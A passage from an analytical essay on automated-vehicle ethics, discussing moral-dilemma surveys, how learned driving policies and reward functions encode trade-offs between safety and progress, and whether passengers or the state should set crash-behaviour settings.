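The other evidence suggests that the book's figures are correct. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 60.0% preferred to save more lives and 39.7% chose equal treatment. Awad and his co-authors noted in their reply that this was the only question on which equal treatment wasn't the most common answer. On Hölzer's reading, support for equal treatment would have doubled to 81.6% in the second study. Yet the new wording reduced that support by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, and a fall from 39.7%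 to 17.9% is within that range. Bigman and Gray also wrote that only the result on lawfulness differed substantially from their first study, which would be strange if the majority on saving lives had reversed.

Studies using other methods have also found a preference for saving more lives. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants drove a virtual car and generally spared as many of the simulated people as possible. This preference is therefore much better established than the one for saving the young, at least when participants know exactly who will die.

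### From preferences to policy

An argument for programming cars according to such results needs four premises:

1. Surveys reveal what people want cars to do.
2. The people who answer represent those whom the cars will affect.
3. The situations in the surveys are enough like the ones that cars face.
4. Policy should follow what people want.

The answers about age are a problem for the first premise. When a change of wording can reverse the majority view, there may be no settled preference to discover. Awad and his co-authors acknowledge in their reply that the two methods may measure different parts of preferences that are inconsistent and not yet settled.

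The second premise fails for the Moral Machine because its users chose to take part. A sample of millions reduces random error but does not correct for this self-selection. Awad and colleagues point out that their users probably resemble the first customers for automated cars. That resemblance helps in predicting sales but is much less useful in setting policy, since automated cars will also affect pedestrians who never ride in them. Hölzer notes that too few people in Africa took part for a distinct African group to emerge. Bigman and Gray's first study used samples chosen to resemble the populations of two countries, which is better evidence, but only for those countries.

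Uncertainty is the main difficulty with the third premise. Moral Machine users knew what kind of person everyone was and who would die, while a planner has only probabilities. A developer who knows that people prefer saving three people over one still doesn't know whether the car should swerve towards a road worker when the "three people" may be blowing plastic. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair partly defend unrealistic cases, suggesting that such cases can reveal what people think is morally important if large populations agree in judging two similar cases differently. But developers also need to know how much weight the planner should give each consideration.

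Even perfect surveys would not justify the fourth premise. The philosopher John Harris, who wrote "The Immoral Machine" (2020), is among those who question whether ordinary people's preferences should inform such policy at all. The basic objection is that what people prefer doesn't establish what is right. For example, Moral Machine users spared dogs more often than criminals, which Noah Goodall cites as an unethical choice in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the website that makes users choose between black and white people. The results could reveal racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted racially biased cars on the road.

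Awad and his co-authors argue that if citizens rejected the ethicists' solution to moral dilemmas and refused to use the cars, the ethicists' work would be useless, so policymakers should at least know what the public thinks. This argument rests on a prediction about what people will accept rather than a claim about what is right. People already ride in robotaxis, although developers rarely explain what the cars would do in a dilemma. So far there is little sign that customers insist on knowing, though a single widely reported death could change that.

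The fourth premise also has a democratic defence. Automated cars impose risks on everyone, so everyone should have some say in how those risks are distributed. This is a good reason to consult the public, but a survey is a poor substitute for a political decision. Participants have usually heard no opposing arguments, and nobody has to defend the result afterwards.

### Collective reflective equilibrium

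Paulo and Kirchmair want public preferences to influence policy without determining it. They use a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed in 2021. It adapts John Rawls's method, in which a person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises both until they fit together.

The collective version starts with survey data instead of one person's judgements. Researchers first remove preferences that come from bias or a badly designed question. They then compare the remaining preferences with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism. The better a policy fits both, the more support it has. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker for unclear cases.

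They apply the method to age. The survey results conflict, since Moral Machine participants favoured the young but 61.1% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred equal treatment. The theories also conflict, since Kant's ethics prohibits distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian would usually favour the young because they have more life ahead of them. Human rights serve as the tie-breaker and include protection against discrimination, so under the method the car should ignore age.

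Hölzer welcomes the method but finds it underspecified. In Rawls's method, principles and judgements correct each other. Paulo and Kirchmair's version seems only to add up their support, and the two don't explain how to balance them. Hölzer also doubts that human rights are an independent consideration, because some of the moral theories already prohibit discrimination. Such a tie-breaker may rule out some policies but still leave several to choose from.

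The method answers the objection that preferences can't establish what is right by relying mostly on theory and rights. Someone who discards the preference for dogs over criminals as a bias must already believe that it is wrong. In the age example, the surveys made no difference to the result. Even if they had all shown the 58.8% preference for the young seen in the 2025 experiment, the theories would still have been divided and the tie-breaker would have given the same answer.

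Surveys have more influence on questions that moral theories disagree about and human rights don't settle. One example might be how long passengers should wait behind a cyclist to reduce her risk by a given amount. Such questions come up on almost every journey, but the Moral Machine covered only fatal crashes.

### Preferences about ordinary driving

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, presented 100 young adults on a university campus with life-or-death emergencies and ordinary driving situations. In one emergency, an empty car with failed brakes approaches a cashier and a lawyer on a crosswalk. Participants rated the relevance of considerations such as physical harm, the pedestrian's responsibility and delay. Four ratings differed significantly between emergencies and ordinary driving: physical harm, psychological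 harm, the legality of the car's action and damage to the car itself. The weights people give these considerations in emergencies may therefore not suit ordinary driving.

The team also asked participants to explain their answers, which the Moral Machine did not do. Someone might spare a child because she can't get out of the way, or because she has had less of her life. The first reason also supports protecting a frail 80-year-old, while the second counts against it. Both reasons lead to the same choice, so a developer can't tell from the choice alone how the car should treat the 80-year-old.

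Some researchers turn survey answers into a formula that a car could use, as Geisslinger did for his planner. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) analysed choice-experiment answers from 87 people, mostly Dutch university students, who each considered 24 scenarios. Participants chose between two actions or no action, based on six features: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, the victim's stage of life, legality and environmental damage.

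The researchers estimated a weight for every level of each feature. Adding the weights gives an option's utility, U, and a higher utility makes people more likely to choose it. Leaving aside the unpopular option of no action, the probability of choosing A over B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(U(B) − U(A)))

In scenarios with serious harm, severe injury has a weight of 0.455 and death a weight of −0.697. If two options differ only in this respect, their utilities are 1.152 apart, and the formula predicts that 76% of people will choose the injury over the death. Overall, the model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two actions.

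In the same scenarios, a car following the formula would kill someone rather than commit a severe traffic violation that left the same person severely injured. A severe violation has a weight of −1.87, compared with zero for a legal action, so obeying the law and killing the person scores −0.697, while the violation and severe injury together score −1.415. Oddly, in scenarios with little or no harm, which have separate weights, the car would commit a severe violation to prevent a minor injury, because that option scores 0.10 and obeying the law scores −0.03.

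The students probably don't believe this. Some may have assumed that a severe violation would endanger other people. The sample of 87 participants is also too small to distinguish the weights reliably, and only 8% relied mainly on a car, so drivers might have answered differently. Gros and colleagues present the formula as a proof of concept, which they want to test in realistic simulations and revise with feedback from society. More participants would make the weights more precise, but if the pattern remained, a developer would still need a moral reason to overrule it.

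## Values learned from data and rewards

The formula built from the students' answers has visible weights, so a developer can find and change the odd ones. A driving policy trained on recordings or rewards also weighs harm to people against time, comfort and obeying the law, but those trade-offs are encoded in millions of internal parameters. To identify them, engineers have to examine the recordings, the formula used to score the policy during training and how the finished policy drives.

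### What a network copies from human drivers

Suppose a network learns by imitating a driver who passed a cyclist at 1.2 metres. If the network proposes passing at 0.9 metres, a standard error measure penalises it as much as if it had proposed 1.5 metres, because both are off by 0.3 metres. The measure doesn't account for harm, even though only the closer pass would put the cyclist in more danger.

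A network that imitates drivers can also learn habits that no engineer would write down as rules. If most drivers roll through a stop sign when the junction looks empty, a network that does the same has a lower error than one that stops. Yoldas and colleagues cite research finding that American drivers keep Black pedestrians waiting longer, and a network could learn this prejudice from images without any label for race.

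When drivers behave differently, the error measure used in training affects whose habit the network learns. Suppose three-quarters of drivers pass cyclists at 0.8 metres and the rest at 1.6. A network that outputs a single distance and is trained to minimise squared error will learn the average, 1.0 metre, a distance no driver keeps. If it is trained to minimise absolute error instead, it will learn the majority's distance, 0.8 metres. Engineers usually pick the measure for technical reasons, but in this example using absolute rather than squared error moves the car 20 centimetres closer to the cyclist.

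Severe collisions are so rare per mile that driving recordings contain almost none. GAIA-1, a model from the British company Wayve that predicts how driving video will continue, learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London, or about 94,000 miles if the average speed was 20 mph. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) cite 7,522 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2022. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so about one pedestrian dies per 425 million miles. At that rate, a set of recordings would have to be about 4,500 times as large as Wayve's to contain one pedestrian death on average.

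The car's own mistakes add to the problem, because a small error can put it somewhere no recorded driver was, such as half a metre over the centre line with a lorry approaching. The recordings contain no example of how to recover from there. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) compared policies trained on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, with and without reinforcement learning. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, which the recordings cover thoroughly. In the hardest scenes, adding simple rewards cut failures by more than 38%.

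### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Rewards can teach a policy about crashes that the recordings lack, but somebody has to decide how many points a crash costs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised a simple way to check that decision. They compare three trips. On one the car arrives safely, on another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and on the third it never leaves its parking space. Each trip earns a total reward. Now imagine a policy that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At some value of p, its average score equals the score for staying parked:

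idle = p × success + (1 − p) × crash

In one illustration, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds rather than ending in a crash, driving and staying parked score equally when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25. Any policy that completes more than one trip in four therefore scores higher on average than a car that never moves, even if it crashes on most of its trips.

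The result is easier to judge as a distance. At the break-even point, the car completes one trip for every three crashes, or a third of a trip per crash. The trip that ends in the crash adds another half. The car therefore covers about 0.83 trip lengths per crash, or 0.83 km if each trip is 1 km long.

The same equation gives the penalty for a stricter standard. Suppose driving should score higher than staying parked only if the car crashes less than once in 100,000 trips. With the other two scores unchanged, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 1.5 million points. Training with such a large penalty is difficult, because an untrained policy crashes constantly, soon learns to stand still and then gains no more driving experience. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as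 the driving improves.

### What published rewards turned out to accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 research papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the reward for crashing halfway through a trip with the reward for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher, so even a car that crashed on every trip would score better by driving than by staying parked. The other two correctly scored staying parked higher but still set a very low standard for safety.

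None of the nine papers' reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest would score driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate roughly, by multiplying the rate for American drivers of that age by 37, but the gap is far too large for errors in that estimate to matter. One of the nine papers was about a racing game and shouldn't be held to this standard.

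Individual reward formulas show how such results come about. In the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress added 1 point and the worst possible collision damage subtracted 0.00002 points. Progress of 0.02 millimetres would offset that penalty, though a crash also ended the run and with it the chance to earn more points. In another paper, a collision subtracted 10 points and overtaking a vehicle added half a point, so overtaking 20 vehicles offset one collision.

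In one of the two papers that ranked the trips correctly, a car learned to cross intersections. It gained 1 point for crossing, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passed. A car that stood still until time ran out would therefore score −1 in a 20-second run and −3 in a 60-second run. Ignoring the small time penalty while driving, a car that tries to cross would match those scores if it crashed on 18% of its attempts with the 20-second limit and 36% with the 60-second limit. The longer time limit therefore doubles the crash rate below which driving scores better than standing still.

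Other faults are harder to express as a crash rate. The reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, not good results. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, makes a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Reward functions also omit some harms entirely, and a car whose reward function has no term for passengers' comfort is not penalised for making them uncomfortable by braking violently.

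All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward formulas by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This process set the weight of a collision relative to a minute's delay, without anyone having asked what that weight should be.

A poor result on this test doesn't mean that the trained policy crashes often. Arriving scores more than crashing, so training favors safe trips whenever the policy can find them. The fault matters when the policy loses many points by avoiding a crash, for example when something blocks the road and it loses points for every second it waits. Companies may also use better reward functions than these papers do.

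### Whether later rewards are better

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same weaknesses three years later. Many papers still used a flat penalty, so a low-speed scrape counted the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Better ones increased the penalty with the car's speed or varied it with who was hit. The reviewers knew of no reinforcement learning system that used Mobileye's safety model in its reward. They repeated the warning that a blocked car may score higher by crashing than by waiting, but did not recalculate the break-even crash rates, so the review can't show whether those rates have improved.

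The reward function that Li and Okhrin published in 2025 is detailed enough to apply Knox and colleagues' test. A car gains 25 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for driving off the road. A stationary car gains nothing, while a car at its target speed gains 0.7 points for its speed every tenth of a second. After 2.2 seconds it has gained 15.4 points, more than it would lose for hitting a pedestrian. If the points are simply added up, as in the test, a smooth drive that ends by hitting a pedestrian after three seconds scores higher than staying still.

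So Li and Okhrin's reward fails the test, even though their paper is about ethical driving. But they don't rely on the reward alone to make the car safe.

### A limit on risk during training

The EthicAR system uses "safe" reinforcement learning, which tracks risk separately from reward. The policy must maximize reward while keeping its average risk below a limit. During training, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to how far the risk exceeds the limit, and it increases the penalty's weight for as long as the excess continues. The risk measure uses Geisslinger and colleagues' formulas and gives equal weight to three principles: minimizing total risk, equality and maximin.

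The policy receives the car's own speed and position, two points on the route ahead, and the relative positions and speeds of up to eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. It chooses a target speed, a sideways position and the time in which to reach them, and conventional software steers the car. Li and Okhrin trained it in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in American cities.

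Because danger was rare, the policy again had little to learn from. The risk cost was close to zero at most moments, with occasional spikes. Li and Okhrin therefore made the algorithm revisit the moments whose reward or cost it had predicted worst. Without this step, the policy failed to stay within the limit.

They then tested the policies on 75 new scenes. These are the average risks under the strictest limit:

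| What training limited | Risk to own vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Own vehicle's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the benefit to other people came from having any limit on risk, even one that covered only the car's own, since a collision usually involves both parties. Counting everyone's risk lowered the risk to others further under all three limits tested, though the difference was small compared with the variation between scenes. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also makes the car safer. Their figures support this under the two stricter limits, but under the loosest one the car was at lower risk when the policy counted only its own risk (0.025 against 0.031).

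One test scene closely resembles the cyclist on the two-lane street. The car is behind a cyclist and the oncoming lane is congested. The policy trained without a risk limit tried to overtake and left her very little room. The policy trained to limit everyone's risk stayed behind her, although the system had no rule about overtaking cyclists.

Li and Okhrin graded the policies with the same risk formula they had used in training, so an error in the formula would go unnoticed. They also assumed perfect perception. The limit applies to the average over many drives, so a policy can stay within it while putting a passenger or pedestrian in great danger on one drive, as long as many other drives are safe.

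### Learning a reward from people's judgements

Li and Okhrin wrote their ethical formula by hand, while Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried to learn one from people, with the method that developers use to make chatbots more helpful. Raters saw pairs of simulated actions in emergencies and chose the more ethical one. A "reward model" learned to predict their choices by giving each action a score, using the same kind of formula that Gros and colleagues used for the students' choices. The researchers then trained the driving policy to earn a high score, 70% of which came from the learned reward and the rest from basic safety terms.

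The system takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, and it can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 such scenarios and described each with 40 numbers representing details such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. They used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing. The goal in the main experiment was to minimize the number of pedestrians injured.

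With human feedback, the policy chose the right action in only 42.5% of the test cases. In about half of the scenarios, it sacrificed itself instead of minimising casualties. When the researchers trained it directly on a reward they had written instead, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters favoured heroism and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the policy faithfully learned human ethics "as humans practice it".

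That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The paper acknowledges that having only two raters, both from a college population, is a limitation. The policy also never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the 200 cases, so a program that always swerved left would have done better overall. A preference for self-sacrifice could explain this if turning right usually meant hitting a barrier, but a preference against intervening could not, because the policy often swerved right. The paper also reports that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the ratings, which alone could produce such a lopsided policy.

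The experiment also included a "Kantian" policy, under which the right answer was always to stay on course. The system learned this reliably, but Mbrice and colleagues note that a program that ignored the scene would have done equally well. They used this policy only to check that the training software worked.

The 90.3% result shows that a network can learn to pick the smallest of three numbers when its reward depends on doing so. No one has tested whether a larger and more varied group of raters could teach a car something better. These raters would also need to judge ordinary driving, since the system is not involved in the decisions that lead to an emergency.

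### Checking plans against people's reasons

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that doesn't use learned values. Its software monitors the car's behaviour and scores it from 0 to 1 for the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses into the oncoming lane. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes too close or follows her closely for more than five seconds. The driver's score falls after the car has spent ten seconds within 12 metres behind the cyclist. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner looks for another route and may reduce its usual penalty for crossing the line.

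They tested this in one simulated scene with a slow cyclist on a narrow road. Without supervision, the car followed her all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With supervision, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, so the car crossed the line to overtake her and arrived in 18 seconds. The software can output the exact reason the car changed its plan, which a learned policy can't reliably do. But it only detects that somebody's reasons have been neglected and has no method for deciding whose reasons should give way. In this scene, the driver's impatience was enough to make the car break traffic law.

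A companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), compares four options in a similar scene: passing a cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights for the three parties, the small gap scored highest, although it gives the cyclist the least room of the three passes, and staying behind scored lowest. A wider pass takes the car further over the line, which lowers the policymaker's score. A close pass lowers the cyclist's score for only part of the trajectory, and the formula averages over the whole trajectory.

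The formula includes a "balance" factor that shrinks the total score when the weights are unequal, to stop one party from dominating. However, it shrinks every trajectory's score by the same proportion, so the same trajectory scores highest with or without it, even if a designer gives the driver nearly all the weight.

### Confucian principles for a language model

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) expressed values in words instead of formulas. They had a language model extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then reduced the keywords by hand to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety and moderation. The model applied the principles to 135 simulated highway scenes and gave its reasoning and an action for each in writing. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, corrected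 the results.

Driving involves no further training. At each step, the software describes the traffic in words and finds the three stored cases whose vehicles are most similar in position and movement. A general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads them and chooses whether to speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. A run succeeds if the car makes 30 decisions without a collision.

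Bi and colleagues also tried several alternatives, with 200 runs of each in three levels of traffic:

| What the model received | Lightest traffic | Medium | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with Confucian principles | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |
| The same scenes without principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Cases with traffic safety rules | 88.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| Cases and instructions to be cautious | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
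| No cases | 84.0% | 70.0% | 57.0% |

The Confucian version did best or tied for best throughout, but drove somewhat slower than the version without principles. In the densest traffic, it beat the best rival system by 25 percentage points, while the version without principles beat that rival by 20. With 200 runs of each version, the five-point difference between them could easily be chance. Good examples of similar traffic seem to have helped more than the Confucian principles did.

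In the densest traffic, a model with cases based on safety rules crashed more often than one with no cases. Those particular cases may have been poor, so the result doesn't show that Confucian ethics is better for driving than safety rules. All the runs were on a simulated highway without pedestrians or cyclists, and even the best version crashed in 28% of the runs in dense traffic. Showing benevolence towards other drivers is also a much easier test of values than choosing whom to endanger.

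### Whether answers predict driving

Other researchers have asked language models what a car should do. Kazuhiro Takemoto, in *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), put the Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer broadly matched people's, but tended to be more uncompromising. All four models are now well out of date. In the more recent tests by Yoldas and colleagues, some small models gave different answers about stopping for a pedestrian when the text mentioned her gender or disability.

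The models in both studies answered dilemmas and did not drive. A dilemma requires one choice between known outcomes, with no time limit. A driver makes many choices in a row, mostly before anyone is in danger, and good intentions are of no use if the driver misjudges distances and speeds. For example, the cautious version of Bi and colleagues' system had the same instructions in all three levels of traffic, but it crashed in 7% of runs in the lightest traffic and 45% in the densest.

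A direct test would give a model the same situations first as questions and then in a simulator, and count how often its actions matched its answers. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, a model's answers to dilemmas are weak evidence of how it would drive. Biased answers are still worth investigating, because the same bias might affect its driving.

### Whether deep learning is unsuited to social values

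Gros and colleagues argued in 2024 that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is a poor way to put society's values into a car. They say a network lacks an explicit model of how things in traffic relate to each other, so it performs badly in situations unlike its training data. Nobody can properly explain its decisions in court after a crash. If engineers discover bad driving in the training data, they can't simply remove what the network learned from it. People therefore lack meaningful control, which for Gros and colleagues includes deciding the car's aims before it drives.

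One proposed hybrid system would use neural networks to recognise objects and predict movements, and an explicit layer to choose actions using a written "ethical goal function". Developers could then improve the car's recognition and prediction without changing the goal function, which regulators could inspect separately.

The claim is too strong if it means that a network can't acquire such values. Li and Okhrin's policy is a neural network, and it learned to stay behind the cyclist by training on a written cost function that counted the risk to her. Gros and colleagues themselves accept that engineers use explicit goals to train networks, select their data and test them, for example on whether they stop at crosswalks. People can therefore decide a network's aims in advance, though they can't be sure that it will follow them in a situation nobody has tested.

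The warning about unfamiliar situations is partly out of date, since Waymo's cars, which run mostly on learned software, have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. But Waymo also represents objects explicitly inside its model and uses a separate check on the model's output, so its record supports a hybrid design at least as well as pure deep learning.

Values that are written down can still be bad. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions written as explicit formulas, and most of them scored a crash higher than staying parked. The formula representing human reasons favoured the closest pass. But a critic can find such faults in a formula with simple arithmetic, before anyone builds a car. By contrast, Mbrice and colleagues could not fully explain why the policy they trained never turned left.

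An explicit layer also depends on the information it gets from the networks. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg applied its written rules to an "unknown object" that it had classified as stationary. Even the best ethical goal function would have failed with the same information. Gros and colleagues also acknowledge that experts have to write and maintain the rules by hand, which is slow and error-prone, and that the computation needed to reason with many rules can become unmanageable.

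How much control engineers have over a hybrid system depends on where they put its explicit part. If it is a cost used in training, as in EthicAR, they have to retrain and retest the policy whenever they change a weight. If it is a fixed check on the network's output, they can immediately forbid passes closer than one metre, but the network still chooses among the remaining options. The goal function that Gros and colleagues want would make that choice too, so a new weight could affect every pass after the next software update.

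If a network supplies the options that a goal function chooses from, the network's training limits the choice. Suppose the network learned from drivers who pass cyclists at about a metre, and it proposes gaps of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. A goal function that favours 1.5 metres can only pick 1.1. To get a 1.5-metre gap, engineers would have to generate wider passes by some other means or retrain the network on drivers who leave more room.

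## Who may set the trade-off

A network that leaves cyclists 1.5 metres of room instead of one makes them safer, but it may delay the passengers or take the car closer to oncoming traffic. Someone has to decide whether the extra room is worth it, and that could be the car's owner or passengers, the manufacturer, or the state.

Makers set most of the trade-off today, because they train the networks. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore letting passengers choose instead. They worry that makers would favour their customers, and that a compulsory impartial rule would discourage people from using the cars.

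### A knob for the passenger

Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, had already argued for leaving the choice to users. He calls technologies moral proxies because they can carry out a moral choice for someone, and he thinks the user should remain responsible for that choice. He draws on medical ethics, where a doctor recommends a treatment but the patient decides.

The comparison between a passenger and a patient works when the passenger risks only her own life. In the tunnel case she would also be deciding whether a child lives, and no patient has that authority over a stranger. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

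Contissa and colleagues imagine a control with three settings. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. A parent could change the setting when a child is on board. If the passengers are safe whatever happens, the car minimises deaths in every mode.

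Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mainly on legal grounds. A human driver who hits a pedestrian to save her own life can often plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in an office is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence covers him. If the passenger sets the knob, the person choosing is again the person whose life is at stake. But she also chooses in advance, perhaps while parked at home, and necessity normally requires a present danger. Contissa and colleagues hold that choosing in advance removes the usual legal difference between acting and failing to act, yet they let the passenger keep the excuse of necessity. They need a further reason why choosing in advance removes that difference but not the excuse.

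They also describe a continuous knob, because real outcomes are uncertain. Its position x, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of another person's. For each action, the car multiplies the probability of a death by the weight of that person's life, then chooses the action with the lower score. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 0.7, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would hit her, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

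At a setting of x, the passenger's life counts x/(1 − x) times as much as the pedestrian's, which is 1.5 times at 0.6 and 19 times at 0.95. A car set to 0.95 would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to set a limit. A limit would make the knob more defensible, but passengers could then choose only within a range set by lawmakers.

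The knob is meant for unavoidable crashes, though a planner could use the same weight on every journey. In the earlier example of three people, crossing the centre line to pass the cyclist, instead of staying in the lane, adds 0.02 to the passenger's risk and cuts the combined risk to the cyclist and the oncoming driver by 0.01. The car would give the cyclist more room only if the passenger set the knob to count other people's risk more than twice as much as her own, so turning it from egoistic to impartial wouldn't help the cyclist.

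Engineers could build such a knob into a learned policy by giving the network the setting as an extra input and changing the reward to match during training. They would then have to test the car at every setting. For shared robotaxis, they would also need a rule for choosing a setting when two strangers riding together want different ones.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would leave people worse off by their own standards. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all choose selfishly.

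In *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) presents their paper with an example of three people in two cars. One car carries one person and the other carries two, and each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone. Suppose a crash will kill everyone in one of the cars, and each car's software has an equal chance of deciding which. One person dies if both cars minimise deaths, compared with an average of 1.5 if both protect their own occupants.

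Johanna is one of the three. Her chance of dying depends on her own setting and on everyone else's:

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect their own occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna's car protects its occupants | 17% | 50% |

If she alone is selfish, for example, she dies only when she is travelling alone (one chance in three) and the other car decides (one in two), so her risk is 17%. Protecting herself lowers her risk by about 17 percentage points in both columns. The others face the same choice, so everyone becomes selfish and everyone's risk rises from 33% to 50%. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require one setting, which they sum up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

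The argument assumes that people don't know which car they will be in, but many do. Someone who always drives alone would die in every crash of this kind if all cars minimised deaths, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. A couple who always travel together would be safer if all cars minimised deaths. Gogoll and Müller, who call their approach contractarian, can ask the solo driver to choose as if she didn't know her habits. But their argument would then rest on fairness rather than self-interest, and she could accept or reject it on other grounds.

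Real differences between settings may also be much smaller than the table implies. In Geisslinger's 2,000 simulated scenes, the selfish planner caused about 4% less harm to its own vehicle than the lowest-total planner and about 4% more harm overall. The selfish setting would benefit a driver only slightly and add little harm to the public in each encounter, although that small increase can still mean many injuries across a country.

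Governments also have milder remedies than a single compulsory setting. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings, and a large enough surcharge would remove the advantage of choosing one. A legal limit on x would reduce the advantage for everyone. Makers could agree on a standard among themselves, but Gogoll and Müller think this is unlikely in a worldwide market, especially if customers dislike the result. Even if the game justifies a common rule, it doesn't show that minimising deaths is the right one. *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles* (Kasap, 2025) also defends compulsory settings that minimise overall damage, but would ban discrimination by features such as sex, wealth, age and race.

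Bracanović rejects both personal and compulsory settings. He argues that selfish settings use other people merely as means, and that a compulsory setting lets the state do the same while taking the decision away from the individual. He compares the compulsory setting to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. More people would survive, but everyone would live in fear. Bracanović wants cars to have no programmed rules for choosing one life over another.

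As with double effect, the objection that a car uses people applies only if its manoeuvre depends on the collision, for example to stop the car. Every car has some setting, since even one that always brakes in its lane distributes risk. A government that required all cars to do that would be imposing a mandatory setting.

### Driving styles that owners already choose

Nobody sells a car with an ethical knob, but Tesla owners can choose how assertively their cars drive. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but a person must watch the road. In late 2021 the company offered profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. It said that a car set to Assertive would follow other cars more closely and change lanes more often to gain speed, and that it might make rolling stops.

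Tesla's rolling-stop function could take a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the software detected no relevant vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in February 2022 and switched the function off with a software update.

In October 2025 Tesla released a driving profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its Hurry profile. NHTSA said it was gathering information from Tesla and that the driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law. The same month, the agency opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had broken traffic laws, for instance by running red lights.

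Such a profile can save the owner time while putting pedestrians at greater risk. Over a mile, a car at 33 mph arrives 11 seconds sooner than one at 30. If a pedestrian steps out just far enough ahead for the slower car to stop in time, the faster car hits her at nearly 14 mph, by the arithmetic used for the Santa Monica crash and even ignoring the extra distance it covers before braking. The owner chose the profile and gets the 11 seconds, while the pedestrian had no say and, unlike a passenger, gets nothing in return.

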